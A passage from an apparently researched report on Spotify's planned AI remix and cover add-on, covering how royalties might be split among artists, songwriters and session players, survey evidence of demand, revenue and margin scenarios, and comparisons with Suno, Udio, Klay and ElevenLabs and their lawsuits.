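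The payment scheme also affects how easily an artist can refuse to take part. With a fixed pool, an artist who refuses loses money whenever fans' versions of other people's songs attract extra plays. If the add-on's revenue goes into the pool, she may earn more without licensing anything. Newton-Rex's worry that popular remixes would pressure musicians to join therefore applies more strongly to a fixed pool.

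#### What counts as a play

Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. According to Spotify, tracks below that level had been earning an average of three cents a month, which often did not reach the people who uploaded them. The minimum does not apply to song royalties.

Most fan-made versions might never reach the 1,000 plays needed to earn recording royalties. If A's 500 extra plays came from 50 versions with ten plays each, and Spotify treated every version as a separate track, none of them would qualify. A would then get $7.69 from the fixed pool instead of $10.45. If Spotify counted the plays toward her original, which has already reached 1,000, she would get the full $10.45.

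Paying by the play could also leave out much of what subscribers are buying. Cirisano told On Point that she expected making remixes to be a bigger attraction than listening to other people's. A fan might make 20 versions of A's songs and never play them again. Spotify could instead pay for each version made, or divide each subscriber's money among the artists that person remixes. Under the second method, if $3 of a fan's $4.50 went to rights holders and the fan remixed only A, the whole $3 would go to A's side.

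### When artist B's voice sings artist A's song

The *Financial Times* reported a plan to pay the original artists, but Music Business Worldwide's summary of that report does not mention payment for a second artist whose voice a fan borrows.

Spotify's existing rules allow vocal impersonation only when the impersonated artist has authorised it. The second artist, B, would therefore have to agree, and would presumably expect payment.

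The usual rules for covers would favour B. When someone streams Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You", the recording money goes to Houston's label and the songwriting money to Dolly Parton's side. The same rule would give B's side about four-fifths of the royalties from an AI cover, although B never sang the song. If the original artist received everything instead, B would get nothing, even though the fan chose that version for B's voice.

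The table divides $7 from 1,000 plays of such a cover, assuming that A wrote the song and made the original recording. The equal split is only an example.

| How Spotify might divide the $7 | A's side | B's side |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the original artist | $7.00 | $0 |
| Same as an ordinary cover | $1.40 | $5.60 |
| Song money to A, recording money shared equally | $4.20 | $2.80 |

The fairest division may depend on how the software makes the cover. If it keeps the original backing, A's label has a strong claim to some of the recording money. If every sound is new, the label would have to negotiate a share in its contract with Spotify.

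Who counts as the "original artist" may be unclear. A subscriber could choose Houston's recording of "I Will Always Love You" and ask for a new performance, which would use Parton's song but none of Houston's recorded sounds. Spotify would need a rule for dividing the money among the writer, the first performer and the performer whose version the subscriber chose.

### Session players, producers and fans

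Spotify and Universal promised payment to participating "artists and songwriters" but did not mention session musicians or producers. Labels usually pay session musicians a fee for the day's work, though union agreements can provide for later payments. Producers often negotiate a percentage of a recording's royalties. Whether either group earns anything from a remix will depend mainly on those contracts, because Spotify pays the label.

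A dance remix might keep the singer's vocal and discard the guitarist's part. The producer could still claim a percentage of the label's income from that recording, but the guitarist would probably receive nothing. If the software generated every sound in a cover, neither the producer nor the guitarist could identify their own work in it.

The main performer's share also depends on contract wording. A contract covering Eminem's early recordings provided a royalty of between 12% and 20% on records sold and 50% on recordings licensed to others. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that downloads from services such as iTunes fell under the 50% clause. Artists with similar contracts could argue that an AI remix is also a licensed use. On $5.60 of recording money, a 50% share is $2.80, compared with $1.12 at 20%.

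Nobody has announced any payment for fans who make versions. Professional remixers usually receive a fee, whereas Spotify's subscribers would pay to make their versions. A subscriber whose remix attracted a million plays might earn nothing. But paying royalties to fans would give people a reason to flood Spotify with versions made only for the money.

Likely users appear to accept that original creators should be paid. Cirisano said the vast majority of the 16- to 19-year-olds in MIDiA's survey agreed that they should.

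### Does Spotify pay performers nothing?

When the host of On Point suggested that the new royalties sounded like a good thing, Krukowski replied that Spotify pays "zero directly to recording artists" and that he did not trust it to start paying them now.

Krukowski is right about direct payments. Spotify says in *How do artists and songwriters get paid?* that it does not pay artists or songwriters directly. But performers can receive Spotify's money through their labels and distributors. Spotify's Charlie Hellman said that musicians who distribute their own recordings keep "the vast majority" of the royalties, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*.

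Krukowski contrasted Spotify with satellite and internet radio services, which pay performers through SoundExchange, a non-profit organisation. Under the compulsory licence for those services in section 114 of US copyright law, half of the royalties go to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artists, and 5% to funds for other musicians and singers who performed on recordings. SoundExchange pays the featured artists directly, so a label cannot keep their share to recover an advance.

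If a service paid $5.60 under that licence, the label would receive $2.80, the featured artist $2.52 and the funds 28 cents. If Spotify paid the same $5.60, an artist with a 25% royalty from her label would receive $1.40, and perhaps nothing until she had repaid her advance. An artist who distributed her own recordings would receive more under Spotify's system, before the distributor's fee. This comparison covers only how the two systems divide a given sum, since radio services and Spotify pay different amounts per play.

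Krukowski's claim that Spotify "dodged" the rules is weaker. In 1995, Congress gave owners of recordings the right to negotiate with interactive services, which let listeners choose particular songs. Spotify entered the US market in 2011. Krukowski argues that many people now listen passively to whatever Spotify plays next, much as they would to the radio. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but a service that plays any song on request is still interactive.

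The add-on would be even harder to fit into the radio rules, because a subscriber chooses a song and asks for a new version of it. The radio licence also does not permit anyone to remix recordings. Spotify and the labels could still agree to pay performers directly, or to reserve part of the money for session musicians. They have not announced any such arrangement, although Hypebot reports that participating artists at Believe and TuneCore will earn royalties from fans' versions.

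### Why songwriters worry about add-ons and bundles

A recent dispute over audiobooks gives songwriters a reason to ask how Spotify will account for the remix and cover service. Spotify added audiobooks to its paid plans, reclassified the plans as bundles, and divided payments between music and book publishers. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects certain streaming royalties for American songwriters, sued. It said Spotify was grossly underpaying songwriters, composers and publishers, according to Fortune's *Spotify inks multi-year deal with Universal Music* (2025). A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2025 but later that year let the collective file an amended complaint.

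A simplified example shows why the classification matters. Suppose a subscription costs $11 and a similar audiobook service costs $10 on its own. Dividing the $11 in proportion to those prices assigns 11/21 of it, or $5.76, to music. If songwriters and publishers receive 15% of the music revenue, their share falls from $1.65 to 86 cents, although the subscriber still pays $11. The actual US formula also includes minimum payments and other calculations.

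Spotify could create a similar dispute by treating part of the add-on's price as payment for software. If it attributed $3 of a $4.50 fee to the AI tool and $1.50 to music, rights holders receiving two-thirds of the music revenue would get $1 per subscriber instead of $3. The 20 subscribers in A's example would contribute $20, not $60. Spotify does have to recover the cost of the computing power used to generate music, but publishers would want a say in how much it deducts.

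A second dispute could arise if Spotify later included remixing in Premium. The price of Premium might rise by less than the add-on had cost, and the companies would have to decide how much of the new price to attribute to remixing. Selling remixing separately makes its revenue easier to measure, but does not determine songwriters' share of it.

Universal's publishing arm negotiated some protection in January 2025, when it signed a direct licence with Spotify covering the United States and several other countries. A Spotify spokesperson said that the agreement kept the bundle but included "a different economic treatment for music and non-music content". According to *Billboard*, as cited by Fortune, this was Spotify's first direct deal with a publisher since a 2018 law reformed American streaming licences. The terms are confidential, and nobody has said whether the add-on uses them.

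Publishers also have a good argument for more than one-fifth of the money from covers. If Spotify kept the usual division for a cover with entirely new sounds, four-fifths of the royalties would go to the owners of a recording the listener never hears. The usual division is easier to defend for a remix that keeps the original vocal. The companies could set different rates for covers and remixes, although a tool that combines the two would make some versions hard to classify.

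### Credit in Spotify's charts

Spotify reportedly plans to count plays of fans' versions towards the original track's position in its charts, which could lead people who see an old song there to play the original. Chart credit does not determine who gets paid, because Spotify could count a play towards the original's chart position and still split the royalties among several people.

Remixes have revived songs before. The host of On Point recounted that "Roses", released by the rapper Saint Jhn in 2016, attracted little attention until a remix reached number one in Britain and Australia in 2020. Cirisano compared success on that scale to winning the lottery and did not expect the add-on to bring that kind of success to dozens or hundreds of artists.

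If plays of fan versions counted toward the original, a song could rise in the chart without any one remix being a hit. A thousand versions with 500 plays each would add 500,000 plays to the original's count, even if nobody played the original more often. The number-one track could be a slow ballad that most listeners knew only as a dance tune.

Artists with organised fans would have an advantage. If 20,000 fans each made five versions and played each one ten times, they would add a million plays to the original. Spotify already pays no royalties on plays it identifies as artificial and removes them from its charts. But these plays would come from real people listening to music they had made, so Spotify would have to decide whether to give them full credit. It could limit how many plays of a subscriber's own versions count, or show plays of the original and plays of fans' versions separately.

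If a fan's version uses artist B's voice on artist A's song, the reported plan would give chart credit only to A's original. B might attract most of the listeners without rising in the charts. An artist deciding whether to license her voice would therefore need to ask about chart credit as well as money.

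## Would listeners pay to make their own versions?

Many young listeners say they want to change the songs they love, but there is little public evidence that they would pay $4 to $5 a month to do it. If 1% of Premium subscribers bought the add-on at $4.50 a month, it would bring in about $165 million a year, less than 1% of Spotify's revenue.

### What MIDiA asked young listeners

The figures closest to Spotify's plan come from MIDiA, Cirisano's research firm, which surveys 1,000 people in each of nine countries every quarter. In June, Cirisano told On Point about its findings on people aged 16 to 19, the youngest group it surveys. In the US, 51% of them thought fans should be free to rework the art and entertainment they love. MIDiA also gave people a long list of ways to alter their favourite songs, such as swapping the lyrics, adding audio filters or changing the speed, and 79% were interested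 in at least one.

The 79% almost certainly describes teenagers, although MIDiA surveys people of every age. MIDiA Research's *Gen AI music and audio modification*, which uses its survey from the first quarter of 2026, puts interest among consumers in general at only "more than half". MIDiA's *The Gen Zalpha reset*, which covers attitudes to remixing, uses the same survey and mainly presents results for 16- to 19-year-olds. It is unclear whether the teenagers behind the 79% were all American or came from all nine countries.

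The two most popular features were changing a song's speed and DJ-style mixing, such as blending one song into the next and adding effects. Neither needs generative AI, and Cirisano pointed out that Spotify already offers mixing tools. Someone who only wants to speed up a song counts towards the 79% but may have no use for the add-on.

Asking about many features also raises the total. Suppose a survey lists five features, each interesting 27% of people, and interest in one is independent of interest in the others. The share interested in at least one would be 1 − 0.73⁵, or 79%. Real interests overlap, so MIDiA's individual figures were probably higher than 27%, but Spotify cannot work out from the total alone how many people want AI covers.

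The American result may also be based on few people. If MIDiA's sample matched the US population, only about 60 of the 1,000 Americans would be aged 16 to 19, and the margin of error on the 51% would be about 13 percentage points. MIDiA may have recruited extra teenagers to avoid this problem.

*The state of music AI*, an earlier MIDiA study by Cirisano and Kahlert, gives some support to Spotify's choice of product. In the early 2024 survey it used, consumers were more interested in modifying their favourite songs than in generating new ones. Cirisano and Kahlert also cautioned that making music creation easy would not make everybody want to do it.

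### Krukowski's objections to the survey

Spotify and Universal both pay for MIDiA's data, and Krukowski argued on On Point that this made the survey a poor guide to what fans want. He said that the companies had supplied leading questions and that the survey covered only teenagers, while he doesn't play for 16- to 19-year-olds.

Cirisano replied that MIDiA's dozens of clients do not decide what it asks, and that its researchers work to avoid leading questions. She offered to send the questions' exact wording to anyone interested. She also said that the survey covered all ages, and that she had chosen the results for teenagers because they are the next generation of customers.

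She was right about who took part, and Krukowski gave no evidence that Spotify or Universal wrote the questions. But his point about age applies to the figures she quoted. A band whose fans are mostly in their fifties learns little from a survey of teenagers, and teenagers often depend on their parents to pay for Spotify. MIDiA also has a commercial interest, since it sells research and forecasts about this market to companies that might enter it. The full questionnaire, with results for each feature and age group, would address more of Krukowski's criticism than the firm's assurances can.

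### Approving, wanting, paying and listening

People can approve of fans remixing songs without wanting to do it themselves, or want to do it without being willing to pay. The 51% figure measures approval. According to Cirisano's paraphrase, that question covered art and entertainment generally and did not mention AI. The 79% figure measures interest in using a feature, without specifying a price.

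MIDiA's 2024 study compared how many people of different ages and listening habits would consider paying for better editing tools, but MIDiA sells those figures and leaves them out of its public summary. Even a high figure would need caution, because it is easier to consider a purchase than to make one every month. A 2025 MIDiA report on AI and music creation found that creators and consumers were interested in AI tools but that "converting users is still an evident challenge".

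In a Deloitte (2026) survey, 61% of respondents said they would cancel their favourite video-streaming service over a similar amount, a $5 rise in its monthly price. A price rise is a harsher test than Spotify's planned add-on, which nobody has to buy to keep Premium, and people who threaten to cancel often stay. Still, $5 is evidently enough for many households to notice.

Cirisano told On Point that MIDiA had not asked people whether they want to hear versions made by other Spotify users, but that she would now like to ask. She expects making versions to be the main attraction, but thinks people will want to share them, if only with friends and family. Christopher Wares of Berklee doubted that there was a huge market for AI remixes and saw more promise in helping fans feel closer to an artist.

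Audiomack, a music-streaming service with its own remix feature, cites a MIDiA finding that almost one in four people aged 20 to 24 hear remixes of songs they like at least once a month. The finding covers remixes by professional producers, which are often very different from an amateur's first attempt.

### What people already do

Audiomack's Audiomod feature is the closest existing test of remixing inside a streaming service. According to MIDiA Research's *Is Audiomod the future of streaming, or just the beginning?*, it lets listeners change a song's speed and pitch, add distortion or echo, and share the result. TechPlugged's *Audiomack’s in-app remix tool Audiomod hits 260 million plays* reports that 30 million users have generated 260 million plays since February 2024, and that use grew by 23% in the past year.

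Audiomod's thirty million users have averaged fewer than nine plays each since the launch. Some probably return every day, while many more try it once or twice. A company selling a monthly subscription needs people who keep coming back. Audiomod also works by changing settings on an existing recording, so its popularity is better evidence of demand for speed changes than for AI covers.

Altered songs are also common on social media. Blas (2025) writes in *Modified audio, in search of a win-win model* that TikTok has many sped-up tracks, relaxed remixes and mashups made without the artists' involvement. Labels have responded by releasing their own sped-up and slowed-down versions. This is good evidence that people enjoy altered songs, but it also means Spotify would charge for something many fans can already get free.

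The add-on would have to offer something better than these free versions, such as a convincing change of genre or a favourite artist's voice on another song. Fans might also pay for permission, so that labels would not take down their work, though most people who speed up songs on TikTok don't seem worried about that.

AI music services provide better evidence that some people will pay. Suno, which makes songs from written descriptions, had about $200 million in annual revenue in November 2025. Its cheapest paid plan then cost $8 to $10 a month, so even if all its revenue came from subscriptions, it had at most about two million subscribers. Spotify would need about three million buyers to reach 1% of its Premium subscribers. It has far more customers to sell to than Suno did, and its reported price is lower. But Suno's subscribers could make entirely new songs, and some hoped to publish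 them.

Krukowski cited a *Billboard* report that Suno had told investors its users make seven million songs a day, and argued that devoted fans alone could not make that many. But the number of songs is a poor guide to the number of users, since 700,000 people making ten songs each could produce seven million. It is a worse guide to the number who pay, because Suno has a free plan.

### Growing dislike of AI music

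More people are trying AI music tools, but surveys suggest that attitudes to AI music are getting worse. The research company Luminate measured "net interest", the share of people who are interested minus the share who are uninterested. It fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The fall was especially large among Generation Z and the younger Generation Alpha, which is a concern for Spotify because MIDiA's most encouraging results also come from teenagers.

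In a 2025 survey described in Bain's *In an AI age people still want the radio star*, about 62% of US consumers said they would be less likely to engage, or would not engage at all, with music made wholly or partly by AI. Music made partly by AI would include a remix with a real singer over an AI-generated backing.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a more recent poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, which found both curiosity about AI music and resistance to it. The poll was conducted for Deezer, a streaming service that competes with Spotify and promotes its own efforts to label AI music. Among people who use music-streaming services, 61% said they would listen to entirely AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year, and 41% wanted to filter it out. In the US, 37% of respondents considered AI a valuable tool for helping musicians, down 17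 points, compared with 61% of respondents in Brazil.

Most of these questions concern music made by AI with little human involvement. A fan who would never play a song by an invented singer might still enjoy hearing a favourite ballad as a dance track. Wendel also reports that views depend on how artists use AI: 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI in production or mixing. Fan-made versions fall somewhere between these cases, because a person made the original song but software makes much of the new one.

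People's survey answers can also differ from what they play. According to the website AI Musicpreneur, Morgan Stanley found that 60% of Americans aged 18 to 29 listened to AI music, for about three hours a week, mostly on YouTube and TikTok. This suggests that disliking AI music in principle does not stop people from hearing it, especially when it is free and appears in their feeds. The finding is much weaker evidence that they would pay for it.

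Some musicians and devoted listeners object strongly. Ross quotes a Reddit user who said in May that they had quit Spotify over its attempts to bring AI into music. Wares said that among the students he talks to, most of them musicians, some were vehemently opposed to such tools, while others were fans of particular artists and could not wait to use them. Cirisano expects a product for "super fans", who are more likely than other listeners to sing, play an instrument or make music.

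### How much the add-on could earn

If a share *s* of Spotify's 306 million Premium subscribers paid $4.50 a month for the add-on, its yearly revenue would be:

revenue = 306 million × *s* × $4.50 × 12

Houghton puts Spotify's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at €4.969 billion, or about $5.57 billion. For comparison, the last column of the table uses four quarters at that rate, or $22.3 billion.

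| Share of Premium subscribers who buy | Number of buyers | Add-on revenue a year | Compared with Spotify's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 million | $165 million | 0.7% |
| 5% | 15.3 million | $826 million | 3.7% |
| 10% | 30.6 million | $1.65 billion | 7.4% |

The remix tool would need about 1.9 million buyers, or 0.6% of Premium subscribers, to match the $100 million a year that Spotify expected from its Audiobooks+ add-on. It is therefore plausible, though far from certain, that 1% of subscribers would buy it. To reach 10%, the tool would have to appeal well beyond the devoted fans Cirisano has in mind.

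All three scenarios assume that every buyer pays $4.50, which is unlikely. Spotify's Premium revenue in the third quarter averaged only about $5.50 per subscriber per month, because many people share family plans, pay student prices or live in countries where Premium is cheaper. For the average subscriber, a $4.50 add-on would raise the bill by more than 80%. Spotify would probably charge less in poorer countries or not offer the tool there at first.

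The scenarios also assume that new buyers replace everyone who cancels. If people kept the add-on for an average of three months, Spotify would need to sell about 12 million subscriptions over a year to keep three million active. This would be a serious problem if most people bought it out of curiosity, remixed a few songs and lost interest.

The catalogue also limits demand. Suppose 30% of Premium subscribers are devoted fans, 30% of those fans find that their favourite artist takes part, and 10% of that group will pay. That gives 0.9% of subscribers, or about 2.8 million people. If twice as many fans could remix their favourite artist, the number of buyers would double, even with the same technology and price. These percentages are invented, but they show why the number of artists matters at launch. Schwarzkopp reports that Luiga said Spotify believed the product was ready, but that a version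 with too few artists would not be a good one to bring to market.

Spotify could also lose money if people who object to AI cancel their Premium subscriptions, which bring in an average of $5.50 a month each. Five cancellations would offset the revenue from about six add-on sales. There is no sign so far of enough cancellations to matter, and people who say on Reddit that they have quit are not a representative sample.

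#### The cost of making each version

Ordinary streaming costs Spotify very little per play once it has paid for the music, but every AI version requires fresh computation. Spotify has not disclosed what that computation costs. If it cost three cents a version, including the ones a fan discards, a subscriber who made ten versions a month would cost Spotify 30 cents, and one who made 100 would cost $3. The people most eager to buy the add-on would be the most expensive to serve, so Spotify might have to limit how many versions they can make.

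Computing costs also make it harder for Spotify to preserve its margin, which Luiga said it wanted to do. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as royalties, was 33% in the third quarter. To earn the same margin, Spotify would have to keep about $1.49 of each $4.50, leaving $3.01 for rights holders, computing and other direct costs. If rights holders received two-thirds of the price, or $3, one cent would be left for computing and the other costs. Spotify would have to pay rights holders a smaller share, deduct computing costs before calculating their share, accept a lower margin or charge more.

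*Spotify all in AI，机会还是泡沫？* (音乐先声, 2026) reports that Spotify set a goal at Investor Day of a 35% to 40% gross margin by 2030. At 40%, Spotify would keep $1.80 of the $4.50, which would reduce the amount left for everything else to $2.70.

### What investors expect

Investors had worried about AI before Spotify announced the tool. Predictions that AI would hurt Spotify's business had sent its share price down sharply, and analysts then submitted at least ten questions about AI at an earnings call in February, according to Complete Music Update's *Spotify is all in on AI* (2026). Record companies were more optimistic about paid AI features. In Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI derivatives as new revenue stream for artists*, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, predicted that all future subscription tiers for devoted fans would include AI tools for creating music.

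At the Investor Day in May, Norström told shareholders that the remix tool would allow "one song to become 10,000 songs". Spotify's shares rose 18% on that day's announcements, according to The Irish Times' *Spotify chief defends AI-generated music* (2026). Krukowski, who put the increase at 16%, argued on *On Point* that the announcement was vague and that its real purpose was to raise the share price.

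The rise in Spotify's share price is poor evidence of demand for remixing, because Spotify presented new financial targets and several other products on the same day. The tool could probably explain only part of the rise, since in the revenue scenarios even 10% take-up would increase Spotify's revenue by about 7%, and much of that would go to rights holders. By late October the shares were down 6% for the year, Houghton reports, before strong quarterly results lifted them again.

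Spotify's executives have since been more cautious. Söderström warned in August that revenue from the tool would take time to become material, which fits the 1% scenario better than the 10% one. Luiga said in November that there was no hurry and that Spotify wanted a model that would last for many years.

The planned research preview may not show whether people will pay, because Söderström did not mention charging the fans who take part. Spotify could learn which versions fans prefer and how often they return, but it would have to charge them to find out how many would pay $4.50 a month.

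## How does the plan differ from other AI music services?

Spotify's add-on would rework songs people already know, whereas Suno, an AI music service with two million paying subscribers, mainly makes new ones. Udio, Klay and ElevenLabs are developing products much closer to Spotify's and hold licences from some of the same companies. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that any of the three had launched.

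Suppose a fan wants a dance version of her favourite folk song. Suno blocks direct requests for a known song or artist, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), but she can describe a dance track with folk influences, then download the new song and release it. Spotify's add-on would give her a version of the folk song itself, provided its artist and songwriters had opted in, but she might not be able to use it outside Spotify.

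| Service | Starting point | Licensors | Real artists' voices | Where versions can go | Who is paid | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's add-on (planned) | Existing song | Universal, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe | Expected in remixes; unconfirmed in covers | All Spotify users can reportedly play them; export unknown | Original artists and songwriters; rates unknown | $4–5 on top of Premium (reported) |
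| Suno (operating) | Text, audio, image or video | Warner, BMG, Believe | Blocks requests for known artists | Suno; limited downloads, which paying users can release | Licensors share revenue; terms undisclosed | Free, $8–10 or $24–30 |
| Udio's Starstruck (planned) | Chosen artist and song | Universal, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe | Yes, with opt-in | Inside the app only | Artists, songwriters and rights holders, for each version made | Two paid tiers; prices unannounced |
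| Klay (planned) | Existing recording | Universal, Sony, Warner | Unclear | Unclear | Copyright owners; terms undisclosed | Subscription; price unannounced |
| ElevenLabs' fan platform (planned) | Existing song | Universal | "Personalized vocal experiences"; no details | Unannounced | Participating artists and songwriters; terms undisclosed | Unannounced |
| MashApp (as of February 2025) | Existing recordings | Universal, Sony, Warner, Kobalt, for selected songs | Original vocals | Unclear | Terms undisclosed | Unclear |
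| Hook (as of February 2025) | Existing recordings | Downtown, Too Lost | Original vocals | Unclear | Terms undisclosed | Unclear |
| YouTube's Dream Track (2023–24 experiment) | Prompt and chosen singer, or existing song | Participating artists and rights holders | Yes, nine singers at first | YouTube's short videos | Terms undisclosed | Free to selected creators |

Among the largest technology platforms, YouTube has come closest to Spotify's idea. In November 2023, it let about 100 American creators generate soundtracks of up to 30 seconds in the voices of consenting singers, including Charli XCX, John Legend and Sia. A year later, it let some creators restyle existing songs for their short videos. Amazon announced in 2025 that its Alexa+ assistant would make new songs through Suno. Apple Music's AutoMix blends one song into the next, and TikTok has tested a feature that makes songs from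 AI-written lyrics. The Amazon, Apple and TikTok features do not make AI covers or remixes of songs the user chooses.

### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, alleging that the companies had trained their models on the labels' recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and licensed its music to the company. Warner reached similar agreements with Udio and Suno the following month.

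Suno agreed to retire its existing models as part of the Warner settlement, as Constantin reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026). Suno replaced them with a new set, v6, on 9 September 2026. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 from scratch without data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

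Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. In August 2026 they added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download protection. Suno admitted obtaining training audio from YouTube, but disputed the labels' right to bring the claim and accused them of extending an unlawful monopoly.

On 18 September, the labels filed another suit against Suno over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they argue Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. At the US maximum of $150,000 per work, damages in that suit could in theory reach $9 billion, more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June. Courts can award far less, but the possible cost gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

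The American court has yet to decide whether Suno's training was fair use. In June, Tech Times expected a ruling that summer (*Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026). Suno was still waiting on 30 October, when it asked the court to pause the newer suit until the ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Sony has not settled with Udio either. It filed another lawsuit in New York in July 2026 after the court refused to let it expand the original one, as Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports.

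On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. Similar organisations in Denmark and Canada have sued Suno too. The publisher Round Hill has filed a claim that could exceed $1 billion, and the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists have sued Suno, accusing it of exploiting their names and likenesses. Suno told Axios that Round Hill's and the musicians' claims were without merit.

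The AI settlements also led the American Federation of Musicians, a union, to sue Warner and Universal in June 2026 over who should get the money. If Spotify's partners do not explain how they will divide the add-on's revenue, they could face similar demands, particularly from session players, whom Spotify and Universal left out of their promises of payment.

### The closest rivals

Udio's planned app, Starstruck, resembles Spotify's add-on more than Suno does. Cherie Hu, founder of the research firm Water & Music, described it in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* after seeing a recording of a private demonstration from April 2026. Fans would choose an artist and a song, then use one of four modes:

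- Cover keeps the words and tune but gives the song to another artist.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording.
- Reimagine keeps the words but replaces all of the music.
- Create puts the fan's own words in a chosen artist's voice, with limits on subject, language and style.

Spotify has announced only covers and remixes. Udio's other two modes would depart further from the original songs, and artists who accept a dance remix might refuse to let strangers write lyrics for their voice.

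Udio also plans to pay artists, songwriters and rights holders each time a fan makes a version, even if nobody plays it again, while Spotify's executives have talked about paying for plays. Songwriters could also earn more on Starstruck. An executive at the publisher Kobalt said the deal would pay them "significantly more" than ordinary streaming. Kobalt's agreement with ElevenLabs splits payments equally between songs and recordings, Hu reports, whereas songs usually get about a fifth of Spotify's royalties.

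Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said the chosen artist's rights holder would own each new recording, although US law may not recognise a copyright in its AI-generated sounds. Starstruck would pay only for the artist and song the fan selects. Sanchez said tracing the influence of other songs in the training data was fundamentally difficult and perhaps impossible. Spotify will have the same difficulty if its model learns from many songs and a subscriber remixes just one.

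Klay has licences from more major labels than either company. In November 2025 it became the first AI music service with agreements from all three majors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (2025). It is building a streaming service that lets people remake existing songs. Sony's agreement with Klay shows that Sony does not object to AI remixing in principle, so its absence from Spotify's add-on may have more to do with the terms.

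ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 10 September that it was developing a separate platform with Universal for remixes, mashups and new interpretations. Universal has therefore licensed at least four companies, including Spotify, to build such products, and does not depend on any one of them succeeding.

Suno also plans products for artists who opt in, which Brody calls "phase two" of its partnerships. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. However, Boisvert (2026) notes in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that neither Suno nor Warner has disclosed how many of Warner's songs Suno trained on or whether artists could refuse. An artist's label may therefore decide for her whether Suno can train on her songs before she chooses whether fans can remix them.

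### Why Universal wanted a walled garden

After settling with Universal, Udio removed its download button in October 2025 and kept users' AI-made tracks on the service. This angered subscribers who had expected to use their songs in videos or release them on streaming services. One called the decision "absolutely unbelievable", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025).

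Suno still allows downloads but began limiting them on 3 September 2026. The $8–10 plan includes 20 a month and the $24–30 plan includes 60, and subscribers can pay for more. Free users get seven in total, for personal use only. People on paid plans can sell the songs they download or put them on Spotify, although Suno does not allow this for remixes of another user's song, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Suno says the limits will make it harder to export music in bulk, but subscribers to the more expensive plan can still download without limit from Suno Studio, its production software.

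Universal has a financial reason to oppose this kind of export. If a Suno user's song got 1,000 of the 100,000 plays that share a $700 royalty pool, its uploader would receive $7 that would otherwise go to other rights holders, including Universal. If a fan-made version on Spotify earned the same $7, the money would go to the original artist's side under the reported plan. Keeping versions inside the service where they were made also makes it easier to count them and remove those an artist dislikes.

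The issue has become part of Universal's dispute with Suno. Hu reports that Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, called Suno's lack of interest in a walled garden a "hat-hanger" in the lawsuit, apparently meaning a point on which Universal could base its case. Suno's Paul Sinclair has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens".

Sanchez defended Udio's approach in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*. He said most artists and rights holders needed a highly controlled system before they would be comfortable with the technology. He also said people might be able to take some songs off Udio in two or five years if everyone involved agreed.

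Udio uses several layers of protection to keep songs inside its platform. It has added software that controls playback on different devices, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). For Starstruck, it also plans to use inaudible watermarks and audio fingerprints. Hu points out that these will work only if distributors and streaming services check for them.

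The restrictions may also put people off. Hu reports that the most popular tracks on Udio get only around 100 plays a month, compared with more than 200,000 on Suno. Hu blames the walled garden, arguing that people remix songs partly to share them and see how others react. That is plausible, but Suno is a larger service and Udio has given its website less attention while working on Starstruck, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the restrictions.

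#### Would Spotify's versions stay on Spotify?

Spotify has not said whether subscribers could export fan-made versions. Hu expects it to keep them on its own platform. Believe's description of a controlled platform and Universal's agreement with Udio also suggest this. All Spotify users will reportedly be able to play the versions, but that would not require exporting them.

Even if Spotify announced that the add-on included downloads, fans might not be able to export their versions. Premium subscribers can already download songs for offline listening, but the files play only in Spotify's app. If Spotify treated remixes the same way, a fan could listen to one on a plane but could not put it in a video or upload it to another streaming service.

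Spotify would find an audience for these versions much more easily than Udio would. If all 788 million Spotify users can play them, a subscriber could share a remix with friends who haven't paid for the add-on. Hu argues that this scale could let people share and react to remixes within the app, even if the audio never leaves it.

### Is this the "first legal way" to remix with AI?

On the August earnings call, Norström called Spotify's model "the first legal way" to take part in the growth of AI in interactive music, which is wrong if taken literally. MashApp had launched 18 months earlier with selected songs from all three majors and Kobalt, according to Billboard (2025). Its rival Hook had licensed music from the distributors Downtown and Too Lost. YouTube had experimented with restyled songs before that. Spotify's tool was still unavailable in early December 2026.

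Norström may have meant a narrower claim. Billboard describes MashApp and Hook as tools for combining and customising existing songs, and does not mention either one generating a cover by another singer. Their catalogues were also so thin that a search for a major artist usually found a few songs or none. Spotify could still be the first company to offer licensed AI covers and remixes from a large catalogue to a mass audience, unless Udio, Klay or ElevenLabs does so first.

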